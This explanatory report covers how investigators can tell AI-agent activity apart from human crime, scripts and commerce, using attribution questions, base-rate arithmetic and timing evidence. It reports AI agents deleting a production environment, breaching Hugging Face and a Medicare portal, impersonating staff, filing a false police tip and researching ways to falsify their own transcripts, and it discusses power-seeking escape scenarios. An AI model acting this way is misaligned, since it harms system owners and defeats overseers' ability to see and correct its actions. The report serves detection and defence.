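# Telling AI-driven activity apart from ordinary human crime and commerce

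## The steps from an unusual event to an AI actor

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses one action after another to reach a goal and carries them out with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Companies and individuals use agents to shop, look things up, write software and manage accounts. In several documented cases, agents have also broken into computer systems. Agents use the same networks as people, and often the same accounts, so anyone who notices something odd on a website, in a bank's records or inside a company network may have to ask whether an AI did it.

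Tracing an unusual event to an AI actor involves detecting an anomaly and then attributing it. An anomaly is an event that departs from a system's normal behavior, whatever its cause. Computer security and fraud control teams have long looked for anomalies. Attribution means establishing who or what caused an event, and on whose behalf. Most of the difficulty is in getting from an anomaly to an attribution.

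In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from traffic carrying the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error, according to Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026), which uses figures from the security vendor Cequence. The count of failures alone has at least five possible explanations. A botched password reset may have locked out real customers, who kept trying. A thief may have been entering stolen passwords by hand, though an average of 41 attempts a minute, day and night, would have required many people. A script, which is a program that follows steps fixed in advance with no AI model choosing them, may have been working through a stolen list. A person may have used an AI tool to write or run that script. Or an AI agent doing a harmless task may have failed to sign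 in and kept going in ways that went beyond its instructions.

Cequence concluded that criminals were using an AI agent's name for credential stuffing, which means trying stolen pairs of usernames and passwords against a site in bulk. The vendor's data also include the opposite case. In September, a new stream of traffic at a large telecom carrier came from an AI agent but was labeled as an ordinary desktop browser. The agent signed in, passed multi-factor authentication, read bills and put devices into shopping carts.

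A fraud department would want to sort out such causes anyway, but AI risk researchers have a further reason to do so. They worry about misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals diverge from those of the people responsible for them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith argues that money, computing power and social influence are useful for a very wide variety of objectives, and that a sufficiently sophisticated planning agent can be expected to take this into account, although he allows that training might steer systems away from such plans. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues describe a scenario in which a "power-seeking agent" escapes the environment where it was running and acquires resources by itself. They judged in June 2026 that existing systems had not fully demonstrated the capabilities this requires, though the gap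 was narrowing fast. Such an agent would leave the same kinds of trace as human criminals, such as payments, rented servers, misused credentials and deceptive messages. People can also release agents on purpose. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates AI worms that humans deploy from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative, and notes that a rogue frontier system would face extra barriers, such as having to steal or recreate its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

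### Five questions in order

The path from an odd event to an AI actor that nobody sent can be laid out as five questions:

1. Is the event anomalous?
2. Did a program rather than a person choose the steps?
3. Was that program an AI model rather than a script?
4. Which model, and whose?
5. Did anyone authorise it?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the next. An anomaly may have a harmless cause, and agents produce many harmless anomalies. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) compared attacks on the files that hold an agent's state with the agent's natural activity. AIDE, a tool that reports changed files, raised an alert in 52 of 55 attacks but also in 32 of 60 natural runs. STIDE, another detector, flagged all 55 attacks and 58 of the 60 natural runs, so its alerts are almost worthless as evidence of an attack.

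Showing that a program was at work is often easier. At the telecom carrier, the evidence came from a browser update. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while the suspicious traffic went from almost no adoption to around 98% in about 48 hours, as one would expect if a single party managed all the browsers. But those browsers could have been running scripts just as well as an AI. In Help Net Security's account, the link to an AI is mainly that the traffic appeared the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent.

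A report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, points out that botnets and worms repeat the same steps on every machine they infect (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent can adapt at each step, which would distinguish its traffic from a script's. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt from March 2026 to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics. The visitor asked for the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and when that also failed, packed a custom program into a web address. Few scripts would contain that sequence in advance, but a stubborn human researcher might well come up with it.

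Adaptation counts against a script, and tireless speed counts against a person. A case for an AI model needs both signs in the same trace, because a person could explain the adaptation alone and a script could explain the speed alone. Even then, a person working with an AI assistant may have produced both.

Laboratory results are more encouraging. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded visits by six AI web agents, human users and conventional crawlers to a website with five controlled scenarios. It reports 100% accuracy in telling these visitors apart using features of their request timing, encrypted connections, browser headers and behaviour on the page. After only three requests, the classifier's F1 score, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, exceeded 60%. However, the classifier chose from a short list of known visitors on a site built for the experiment, and an investigator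 with an unusual log has no such list.

If the visitor was an AI model, identifying the model and who is behind it involves several parties. The provider is the company that hosts the model and can see the requests sent to it. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and control loop. These parts can come from different suppliers, as a Chinese case shows. Exame's *'Eu sou o Claude'* (2026) reports that a group called Swarmchasers followed agents that were trying to get data out of Amap, Alibaba's map service. The group traced the activity to Tencent's cloud and exchanged messages with the agents, some of which identified themselves as Claude, the model of the American developer Anthropic. However, the agents' code did not look like the code that Claude models produced in comparison tests, and Swarmchasers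 never established which model the agents used.

Even if investigators firmly identify the model, they still won't know who operated it, because a provider has many customers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines "agent attribution" as finding the operator responsible for deploying the agent. Investigators of human hacking have long used habitual techniques to link intrusions to particular groups. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that this could become much harder once attackers adopt AI agents, because different groups' techniques may converge.

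Authorisation comes last because checking it requires finding someone responsible for the agent. AI-driven activity is activity whose steps an AI model chooses, regardless of who set the goal. Unauthorised AI activity is AI-driven activity that nobody responsible for the system requested or approved. A thief's agent that steals as instructed is a tool in a human crime, and Bollinger and colleagues exclude such malicious use from their study for that reason. Cases that start from a legitimate task are harder. They report that in December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix, chose to delete and rebuild the production environment as the most efficient solution, and caused a 13-hour outage. Its operator had approved the agent and the task, but is unlikely to have approved the deletion.

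Activity that the operator sees as a test may still be an incident to the owner of the target. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research organisation's site and impersonated staff during an outside party's alignment evaluation.

### The six questions of the IAPS report

In a May 2026 IAPS report, Mittelsteadt and colleagues divide the problem differently, into six questions that detection of AI agents must answer.

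| Question in the IAPS report | Counterpart among the five |
|---|---|
| Which activity is agentic, and which is human-directed? | Program or person; AI model or script |
| Is the agent within its authorised boundaries? | Authorisation |
| Is its behaviour malicious? | None |
| What techniques, models and components does the attack use? | Which model (in part) |
| Is this an isolated incident or part of a campaign? | None |
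| Who is responsible, and under whose authority is the agent acting? | Whose model; authorisation |

The IAPS list is for defenders deciding how to respond to an attack, so it covers malice and campaigns and assumes there is an anomaly. Its first question, whether activity is agentic or human-directed, is imprecise, because an AI agent working for a thief is both, and an ordinary script, which makes no choices, doesn't fit either description well. For someone starting from an unexplained event, a script is the alternative they most need to rule out, so it deserves a separate question.

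The lists also differ on when to ask about authority. Mittelsteadt and colleagues put this question second, which makes sense in a network whose owner keeps a register of permitted agents. They recommend verifiable identifiers for that purpose, starting with critical infrastructure. If an unknown visitor has no identifier or a false one, someone has to find the operator before asking about authority.

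### Four places from which to look

Which of the questions an investigator can answer depends on the evidence available to him. The target can see which pages the visitor requested, which accounts it used and which files it touched. The target also knows its own normal traffic better than anyone else does. But it can't see the model, session or customer account behind the visitor's actions, as Chocron and colleagues explain. On 18 July 2026, a Philadelphia police website received a false tip about an unsolved homicide, which was marked as spam and went no further. Anthropic did not disclose until October that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted the tip while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Such delays are not unusual. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity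 websites in US, Australia* reports that an OpenAI model gained access to non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June, and that OpenAI notified the responsible agency twelve weeks later, on 10 September.

An agent has to pass through intermediaries such as banks, cloud hosts and platforms. A bank can see who paid whom, and a cloud host can see who rented a server and where its traffic goes, but these records may not show whether a person or a program made the decision. Bollinger and colleagues put most hope in traffic to the model providers, because an agent that relies on a hosted model must send every step of its reasoning there, and only a few cloud companies carry that traffic. They also point to unusual bills and purchases of computing power. An intermediary sometimes sees more than anyone intended. The Thai data request came to light because the agents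 had routed their traffic through urlquery.net, a web security service that scans addresses and publishes many of the results. In a report published by the AI research lab Transluce, Cable and colleagues found some 30,000 scans there that potentially came from agents. They compared targets, tactics and timing to link two of three attempted hacks to a swarm of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. They are much less confident about the earliest records, from November 2025, and they cannot rule out successful attacks that left no public record, because the service also runs private scans.

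The provider sees more of the model's activity than anyone else, but little of what happens outside the model. According to Chocron and colleagues, it can log the input, output, time, session and customer account for each request. It cannot see the agent's tools, the agent's actions on other people's systems, or what the operator's software does to a text before passing it on. A provider may therefore hold the decisive record without knowing that it matters, while the victim does not know which provider to ask. Investigators attributed the July 2026 intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face only when the victim's investigation and OpenAI's connected. Where the operator runs a model on its own hardware, there is no outside provider to ask.

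The remaining source of evidence is the operator's own machines, which hold the harness, the instructions and often a transcript of the agent's work. They offer the best evidence on authorisation, since they can show what the agent was told to do. They can also help establish motive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on transcripts read at OpenAI, concludes that the agents in the Hugging Face case seemed mainly to want to understand how a test scored them. An outsider needs the operator's cooperation, or legal force, to see any of these records. The records also have limits. In the experiments of *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, system logs correctly identified the agent as the author of a changed file in all 21 attacks examined and in all 21 matching cases of legitimate activity, so they could not be used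 to tell whether a change was legitimate. More troublingly, METR reports that the agents it studied had researched ways to falsify or delete their own transcripts.

### Three challenges for detection

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect all this to become harder, for three reasons. The first is that agents vary their behaviour. Much of today's detection relies on signatures, which are observable traits more common with one kind of actor than another, and a signature has to recur before anyone can learn it. In 2025 Google documented PROMPTFLUX, malware that contained instructions for an AI model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that early research has found some detectable signatures of agents, but predict that these will be harder to establish and shorter-lived than those of conventional attacks. However, the results of *Whose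 Agent Are You?* give some reason to think that agents which are not trying to hide remain quite recognisable.

An AI provider may see only part of an operation. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, that used its Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations. Anthropic could see much of the operation because much of it ran on Anthropic's own product. Attackers have since combined models from different companies, as in a campaign against Mexican government bodies that used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each provider then receives only some of the requests, which may look harmless on their own.

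The remaining challenge is the number of events to investigate. Security teams manage their alerts partly by assuming that sophisticated attacks are rare, so people carefully investigate the few that look sophisticated and handle the rest routinely. If computing power becomes the main limit on skilled intrusion, many targets in different industries and countries could face such attacks at once. Analysts would then have to work through the same questions for far more events than they can now examine by hand, and many of the systems they use to share warnings are organised by industry and country.

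## How much human and automated activity surrounds an AI's actions

How far an analyst can trust an alarm about an AI agent depends largely on the other activity around it. Odd logins, payments and posts are very common, and most come from people or scripts. Several public bodies and companies publish counts of this activity, but they count different things, and each count misses a lot.

### Fraud and hacking

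The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints of online crime for the FBI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses for 2025. The centre received 859,532 complaints the year before, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Each complaint is a victim's own account. FBI analysts review complaints where appropriate and assign a crime type and an adjusted loss. Some people file more than one complaint.

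Cyber-enabled fraud, in which criminals use the internet or other technology to cheat people, accounts for 45% of the complaints and 85% of the losses. About 10,000 complaints, or 1% of the total, involve hacking in the narrower sense, which the FBI divides into data breaches, ransomware, malware, botnets and SIM swaps (in which a thief takes over someone's phone number). These complaints are a poor measure of how much hacking there was. Some ransomware victims give no loss figure and others go straight to an FBI field office, so the FBI describes its own figure of $32 million for ransomware losses as artificially low.

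In 2025 the FBI also began to label complaints as AI-related. It counted 22,364 of them (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). A complaint gets the label if it mentions artificial intelligence. The examples in the FBI report are mostly cloned voices, fake videos of celebrities and chat messages written by a model. A person may still be choosing every step in such scams, so the label covers much more than AI-driven activity. The report breaks down about 13,500 of the AI-related complaints by crime type, and only 144 of those fall under the cyber threat categories.

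The label also misses cases where the victim didn't notice the AI. Investment scams with a reported AI element cost victims $632 million, out of more than $8 billion lost to all investment scams. The FBI takes this gap as evidence that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be right, but the gap would look the same if most of these scams involved no AI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, gave Congress a second, larger US count in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported losses of $15.9 billion. The FTC's database takes in reports from nearly 180 sources, including IC3, so adding the two totals would count some frauds twice.

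Both totals leave out most fraud. Research cited by the FTC found that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Allowing for this, the agency estimates that fraud cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, though they reported just over $12 billion. These estimates are very uncertain. For people aged 60 and over, the FTC's estimates for 2024 range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion depending on the method, compared with $2.4 billion reported, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*.

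*The Scam Economy*, from the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, multiplies the losses reported to the FBI by 7.1 to estimate $148.2 billion in losses for 2025. The group's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, which matches the FBI's $893 million multiplied by the same 7.1. Applying that multiplier to AI fraud assumes that it goes unreported about as often as other fraud. But a case can be missing from the AI fraud count either because the victim never reported it or because the victim reported it without knowing that AI was involved.

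Surveys ask a sample of the population about crime, so they can count crimes that victims didn't report, though not ones they didn't notice. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates from its crime survey that there were 4.2 million fraud incidents in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, 31% more than the year before. The FTC received fewer reports, 3 million, even though the United States has over five times as many people. The ONS survey also found that computer misuse fell by 32%, to around 692,000 incidents, so fraud and hacking don't necessarily rise together.

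### Suspicious payments

Banks also report on their customers. In the United States, their reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Three years earlier, it received 4.3 million.

A suspicious activity report is much closer to a record of an anomaly than to a finding of crime. A bank has to file one on transactions of $5,000 or more if it suspects money laundering or another offence, or if the transaction is out of character for the customer and the bank can't find a reasonable explanation. Someone who sells a car for cash, starts a business or lets an AI agent manage a bank account could meet the second test. None of FinCEN's listed filing criteria depends on whether a person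 or a program made the payment.

It is hard to tell how many of these reports describe real crimes. FinCEN publishes figures on how investigators use them. In fiscal 2025, the FBI arrested 5,957 people tied to reports from FinCEN's database, which also holds routine reports of large cash transactions. Reports prompted 11.7% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal branch opened that year. Neither figure gives a success rate, because one case may draw on many reports from several years.

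The count also depends heavily on a few institutions. About 335,000 businesses and other filers send FinCEN reports of some kind, but the ten largest filers of suspicious activity reports submitted about 45% of those reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. If one of the ten changed its monitoring software's settings, the national total could change even if crime did not.

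### Fake accounts and automated traffic

Meta reported removing 1.4 billion fake accounts from Facebook in the last quarter of 2024 and estimated that about 3% of the site's monthly users were still fake. The number of removals reflects spam more than influence campaigns, because spammers register accounts in bulk and Meta deletes many of them within minutes. The total swings by hundreds of millions from one quarter to the next. Influence campaigns are far fewer. Meta said in December 2024 that it had taken down around 20 new covert influence operations that year, though a single operation can run many accounts and nobody outside the company can check how many operations it missed.

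Automated web traffic is even harder to measure, because no public body tracks it. The security company Imperva estimated that programs produced 51% of web traffic in 2024 and that malicious bots produced 37%. Imperva sells protection against bots and sees mainly its own customers' websites. Its estimate also depends on recognising bots. The AI agent that visited the telecom carrier was labelled as a desktop browser, so any system that relied on that label would have counted it as a person.

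Much of the automated traffic would reach even a computer that nobody had any reason to visit. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, published in September 2026, Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, estimates that an empty server listening on commonly attacked ports would probably record hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day. These come from botnets, programs testing stolen passwords and scanners looking for known flaws. WannaCry is still one of the sources, because the fix Hutchins triggered stopped it from encrypting files but not from spreading. He adds that when a company's head of security talks about millions or billions of attacks a day, they usually mean this noise.

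### Axelsson's argument

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson showed that an alarm is more likely to be false when ordinary activity vastly outnumbers the events it is meant to detect. The base rate is the share of all events that have the cause in question. The fallacy is to judge an alarm only by the quality of the detector and ignore how rare those events are.

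Axelsson imagined a computer system that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so 20 records in a million are evidence of an attack. If a detector catches all 20 but also raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, it produces about ten false alarms a day, and a third of its alarms are wrong. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, about 98% of its alarms are wrong. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its false positive rate (the share of harmless events that set off an alarm) than by its ability to catch attacks. He also worried that security staff who see mostly false alarms will learn to ignore every alarm.

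The same reasoning applies to a test for AI agents, and Bayes' rule in its odds form makes the arithmetic short. Odds compare the cases where something is true with the cases where it is false, so one AI-driven event in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999. The rule is:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the alarm is if an AI acted than if something else did. A test that catches 90% of AI-driven events and has a false positive rate of 1% has a likelihood ratio of 90 divided by 1, or 90. If the odds that an AI acted were 1 to 9,999 before the alarm, they are 90 to 9,999 after it, or about 1 to 111.

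Counting events gives the same answer. If 100 of a million events are AI-driven, the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. That makes 10,089 alarms, of which fewer than 1% are correct. Catching all 100 AI-driven events would barely raise that share. If the test still caught 90, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% for half the alarms to be correct.

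The figure of one AI-driven event in 10,000 is invented, and it may be much too high for some kinds of traffic. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) reports eight possible AI agents among some 8.1 million attempts to hack decoy servers, or about one in a million. At that rate, the test above would give around 11,000 false alarms for every correct one. But these results date from before AI agents became common, and they cover only one kind of service.

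The problem is much worse when security staff try to identify an AI than when they look for some other kinds of activity. On MalwareTech, Hutchins points out that certain alerts, such as those for programs that copy stored passwords out of a computer's memory, are almost never false alarms. He recommends disconnecting the affected machine from the network at once and investigating afterwards. This works because ordinary users have no reason to copy passwords that way. There is no comparable rule for most signs of an AI agent, because people and scripts do nearly everything that agents do.

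### When a second signal adds nothing

One remedy is to run a second test. If it is as good as the first and independent of it, the odds rise by another factor of 90, from 90:9,999 to 8,100:9,999. About 45% of the events that both tests flag are then AI-driven.

Independence here means that, among events that aren't AI-driven, the second test is no more likely to flag those the first test flagged than the rest. The same must hold among AI-driven events. The general rule is to multiply the odds by the second test's likelihood ratio among events the first test flagged. If the second test merely repeats the first, it flags all of those events again, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

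Most real pairs of tests fall in between. Suppose the second test catches 90% of the remaining AI-driven events but also wrongly flags 80% of the first test's false alarms. The share of correct alarms rises only from 0.9% to 1.0%. The table gives the results for a million events, 100 of them AI-driven.

| Events flagged by | AI-driven | Other | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
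| The test and an exact repeat | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two tests that share 80% of false alarms | 81 | 7,999 | 1.0% |
| Two independent tests | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three independent tests | 73 | 1 | 99% |

Each added test also rules out some AI-driven events. Three independent tests leave almost no false alarms, but they miss 27 of the 100 AI-driven events.

Speed, scale and regularity often all result from the use of a program, whether or not it is an AI. An analyst looking at the failed sign-ins at the online marketplace described earlier could list the pace, the volume and the lack of breaks as three findings, but a simple password-testing script would produce all of them. Once the analyst has noticed the pace, the other two add little evidence about whether an AI was involved.

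Even a perfect test for automation provides only limited evidence that a visitor is an AI agent. Suppose a test flags every program and never flags a person. If half of all other visitors to a website are programs, as Imperva's estimate suggests, the test flags that half along with the AI agents. Its likelihood ratio is 2, so a flag raises the chance that a visitor is an AI agent from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000. The ratio would be close to 1 on the empty server that Hutchins describes, or on a stock exchange where programs place most of the orders. Reworr and Volkov used response times only to rule out people, because most of the ordinary bots that attacked the honeypot replied within 1.7 seconds, as their own test agents typically did.

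Two signs help most when they rule out different explanations. Speed helps rule out people, and adaptation helps rule out scripts. Suppose half of the background activity comes from people and half from scripts. A speed test flags all the scripts and 1% of the people, while an adaptation test flags all the people and 1% of the scripts. If AI agents always pass both, each test alone has a likelihood ratio of only about 2, but together they flag 1% of the background and have a likelihood ratio of 100. The real figure would be lower, because some people using scripts or AI assistants would pass both tests. Even so, the example suggests that investigators should focus more on which explanations each sign rules out than on the number of signs.

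### Why nobody knows the base rate

All these calculations need a starting figure, and there isn't a reliable one. The FBI's 2.2% and the honeypot's one in a million differ by a factor of more than 20,000. Much of the difference comes from what they count. A complaint may describe months of contact with a scammer who used an AI-generated photograph once, while the honeypot logged every attempt by every botnet. Neither figure measures the share of a particular crime, such as bank break-ins, that AI agents carried out.

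News coverage distorts the picture further. Hutchins notes on MalwareTech that every attack involving any AI makes headlines, while ordinary phishing doesn't. His example is PromptLock, which the press and security companies discussed for weeks as the first AI-powered ransomware. It turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in a real attack. Security companies also have products to sell. Hutchins discusses a 2026 report in which the security firm CrowdStrike claims an 89% rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI, but points to only a handful of such attackers. That figure would presumably include attacks in which someone used AI just to translate an email, even though the AI chose none of the steps.

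Hutchins thinks AI-automated attacks are still extremely rare. His opinion deserves some weight because he has spent more than a decade studying criminals' infrastructure from the inside. He gives the plausible reason that criminals can already buy phishing, malware and access to company networks as cheap services, so most have little need to build something new with AI.

But his impression has its own bias, because analysts can only count the AI attacks they recognise. Hutchins argues that AI mostly automates well-documented techniques. If so, many AI-driven attacks would look like ordinary ones in the logs, and analysts would record them that way. The false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police was marked as spam, and presumably would have stayed that way if Anthropic hadn't found it. Analysts who believe that AI attacks hardly exist will also be less inclined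 to look for them, which keeps the count low.

So the headlines exaggerate the number of known cases and leave out the unrecognised ones, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger. A sensible analyst would therefore try several base rates and check whether the conclusion holds for each. With the test from the worked example, an alarm is more likely right than wrong only if more than about one event in 91 is AI-driven. If the analyst can't defend a base rate that high, the alarm justifies only further investigation.

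The base rate should also fit the case. Almost all traffic to an empty server comes from botnets and scanners, but an intruder who has spent an hour moving through a company's network belongs to a much smaller group. AI agents could make up a larger share of that group than of internet traffic as a whole. Nobody has measured this either, but using the rate for all traffic would probably make an investigator too sceptical that an AI agent was involved.

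### When criminals adopt AI

The base rate of AI-driven crime would rise if AI spread among criminals. It could rise quickly if the services that criminals already buy start to include AI agents, since the buyers wouldn't have to build anything themselves. Published figures will be slow to show the change. The FBI has only one year of data on AI-related complaints, and the number may rise simply because more victims think to mention AI.

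When AI-driven events are more common, an event that a test flags is more likely to be AI-driven. Suppose the share of AI-driven events rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, while the test's error rates stay the same. Of a million events, 10,000 are then AI-driven. The test correctly flags 9,000 of them and wrongly flags 9,900 other events, so 48% of its flags are correct, up from less than 1%.

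Finding unauthorised AI activity gets harder at the same time. Suppose that ten events in every million come from agents doing something that nobody responsible for them asked for or approved, and that this number stays constant. Those ten are among 100 AI-driven events at the lower base rate and among 10,000 at the higher one, where the rest come mostly from criminals' agents following instructions. The test flags nine of the ten in both cases, but those nine are among 10,089 alarms at the lower rate and 18,900 at the higher rate.

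Even if an AI detector were perfect, 9,990 of the 10,000 events it flagged would not be the kind the investigator is looking for. Permitted agents that shop or look things up for their owners would add more irrelevant events. An agent that steals login details on its own initiative may leave the same traces on the victim's server as one that a thief sent to steal them, so the traces have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for distinguishing the two. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the operator told the agent to do.

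## Speed and timing

Nearly every computer system records when things happen, so timing is often the first evidence an investigator has. Timing can mean four things. Reaction time is the delay between an event and the visitor's response to it. Rate is how many actions the visitor takes per minute or hour. Regularity is how evenly spaced those actions are. Hours of activity are the times of day and days of the week when the visitor is active.

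| Measure | People | Scripts | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Seconds to minutes | Often a fraction of a second | About a second to minutes |
| Rate of actions | A few a minute by hand | Up to thousands a second | Low for one agent, high for a large group |
| Regularity | Uneven, with bursts and breaks | Often very even | Even if the harness uses a timer, otherwise uneven |
| Hours of activity | Gaps for sleep and often weekends | Any | Any, but often tied to the operator's schedule |

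AI agents overlap with people or scripts in every row. One reason is that an agent can write and run a script, and the activity then has the script's timing.

### Reaction time

A person has to read the screen, decide what to do and type. If a visitor answers long, unexpected messages in half a second, nobody is typing the answers, but a script could be sending them. An AI agent is usually slower than a script because its model has to generate text before the agent can act. Hutchins, writing on MalwareTech, puts the speed of leading models at 30 to 400 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At those speeds, a model takes 0.13 to 1.7 seconds to write a 50-token command. Writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning first adds 5 to 67 seconds.

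An agent that reasons very little can react about as fast as a script, as the test agents at the honeypot described earlier did, while one that reasons at length may take as long as a person. Delays between these extremes are more informative. A script would have no need to wait 10 or 20 seconds before each long, well-formed command, and few people could read the last result and write the next command in that time, though someone copying commands from an AI assistant might.

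An intrusion on 10 May 2026 shows delays of this length. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes eight remote sessions in 113 seconds on a server that the attacker reached with a stolen key. The five start times it gives are 8 to 22 seconds apart. Clark, who works for the security company Sysdig, believes an AI agent was responsible, but he doesn't base this on speed because he says sophisticated scripts are also fast. He asks instead whether the attacker wrote the commands before or during the session.

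Some of Clark's figures conflict. He describes the pace both as one block of commands every 10 seconds and as "sub-second", and his start times are much closer to the first. He also says the whole attack took less than an hour, but his timeline runs for 69 minutes, including a 48-minute pause before the attacker used the first stolen credentials. Clark suggests the attacker was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another during the pause. A person could well have done that part, even if an agent ran the fast sessions at the end.

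In another case, Sysdig used the name JADEPUFFER for what it considers the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. The attacker once went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds, according to Security Magazine, and the security press made much of this speed. A person could correct a mistyped setting in that time, so the figure means little unless we know how much the fix involved. It also doesn't show who was in charge. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, reports the view of Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, that a human operator was still directing the model.

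### The pace of the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face said that the agents that broke into its systems in July 2026 worked at "machine speed", in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company later published a reconstruction, which makes it possible to calculate the pace. It recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That period is just under 108 hours:

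17,600 actions ÷ 108 hours ≈ 163 actions an hour, or 2.7 a minute

The pace varied a lot from day to day. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 actions for the busiest day, 11 July, or about 320 an hour. It gives 1,135 for 10 July, or about 47 an hour, which one person could keep up by hand for a while.

Any scanner is faster than the agents were. The failed sign-ins at the online marketplace described earlier came at 41 a minute, nearly eight times the agents' combined pace on their busiest day. METR estimates that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, so they averaged about 11 recorded actions each that day. The true average must be higher, because the reconstruction covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. Most of the evidence came from logs on an outside server that the agents used as a base. The agents spent only about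 two and a half of the four and a half days inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure, according to skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Someone with only the company's own logs would therefore have calculated a different rate.

The attackers kept changing their approach after failing, at that pace and for days, which is harder to explain. Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's account, reports that most of the 17,600 actions "went nowhere", but together they gave the attackers a way in. This is evidence against a script, which would be unlikely to adapt to failures, and against a person, who would be unlikely to do so that quickly for days.

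For each failed action, investigators could record how long the visitor took to try something else, whether the new attempt was really different, and whether it used information from the error message. Suppose a visitor asks for a file, receives an error that mentions another folder, and searches that folder 20 seconds later. A quick person could do this, and so could a script with the right fallback. But without an AI, making hundreds of such changes in a day, in response to many kinds of obstacle, would require either a script whose author had foreseen them all or a team of skilled people working in shifts. The total of 17,600 doesn't measure these changes, so by itself it is weak evidence of an AI.

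### The dispute over "machine speed"

Hutchins argues on MalwareTech that the phrase "machine speed" is marketing. Automated attacks were very fast long before language models existed. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, reached 10% of the internet in less than a day. In 2003 another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins says the WannaCry worm could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

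Hutchins acknowledges that people still do one important part of many attacks largely by hand. After breaking into one computer, they look for passwords and move on to more important machines. CrowdStrike's "breakout time" is the time an attacker takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. The average for criminal groups fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. But breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Hutchins also thinks that a simple script could handle this stage on most networks, and that criminals haven't bothered to write one because they already succeed often enough.

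If Hutchins is right, a fast breakout is poor evidence of an AI agent. The Hugging Face case gives him some support. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from their first foothold to full control of servers. This is about ten times CrowdStrike's average breakout time, although the agents' milestone was different and probably more demanding. Hutchins found no reliable comparison of breakout times for AI and human attackers.

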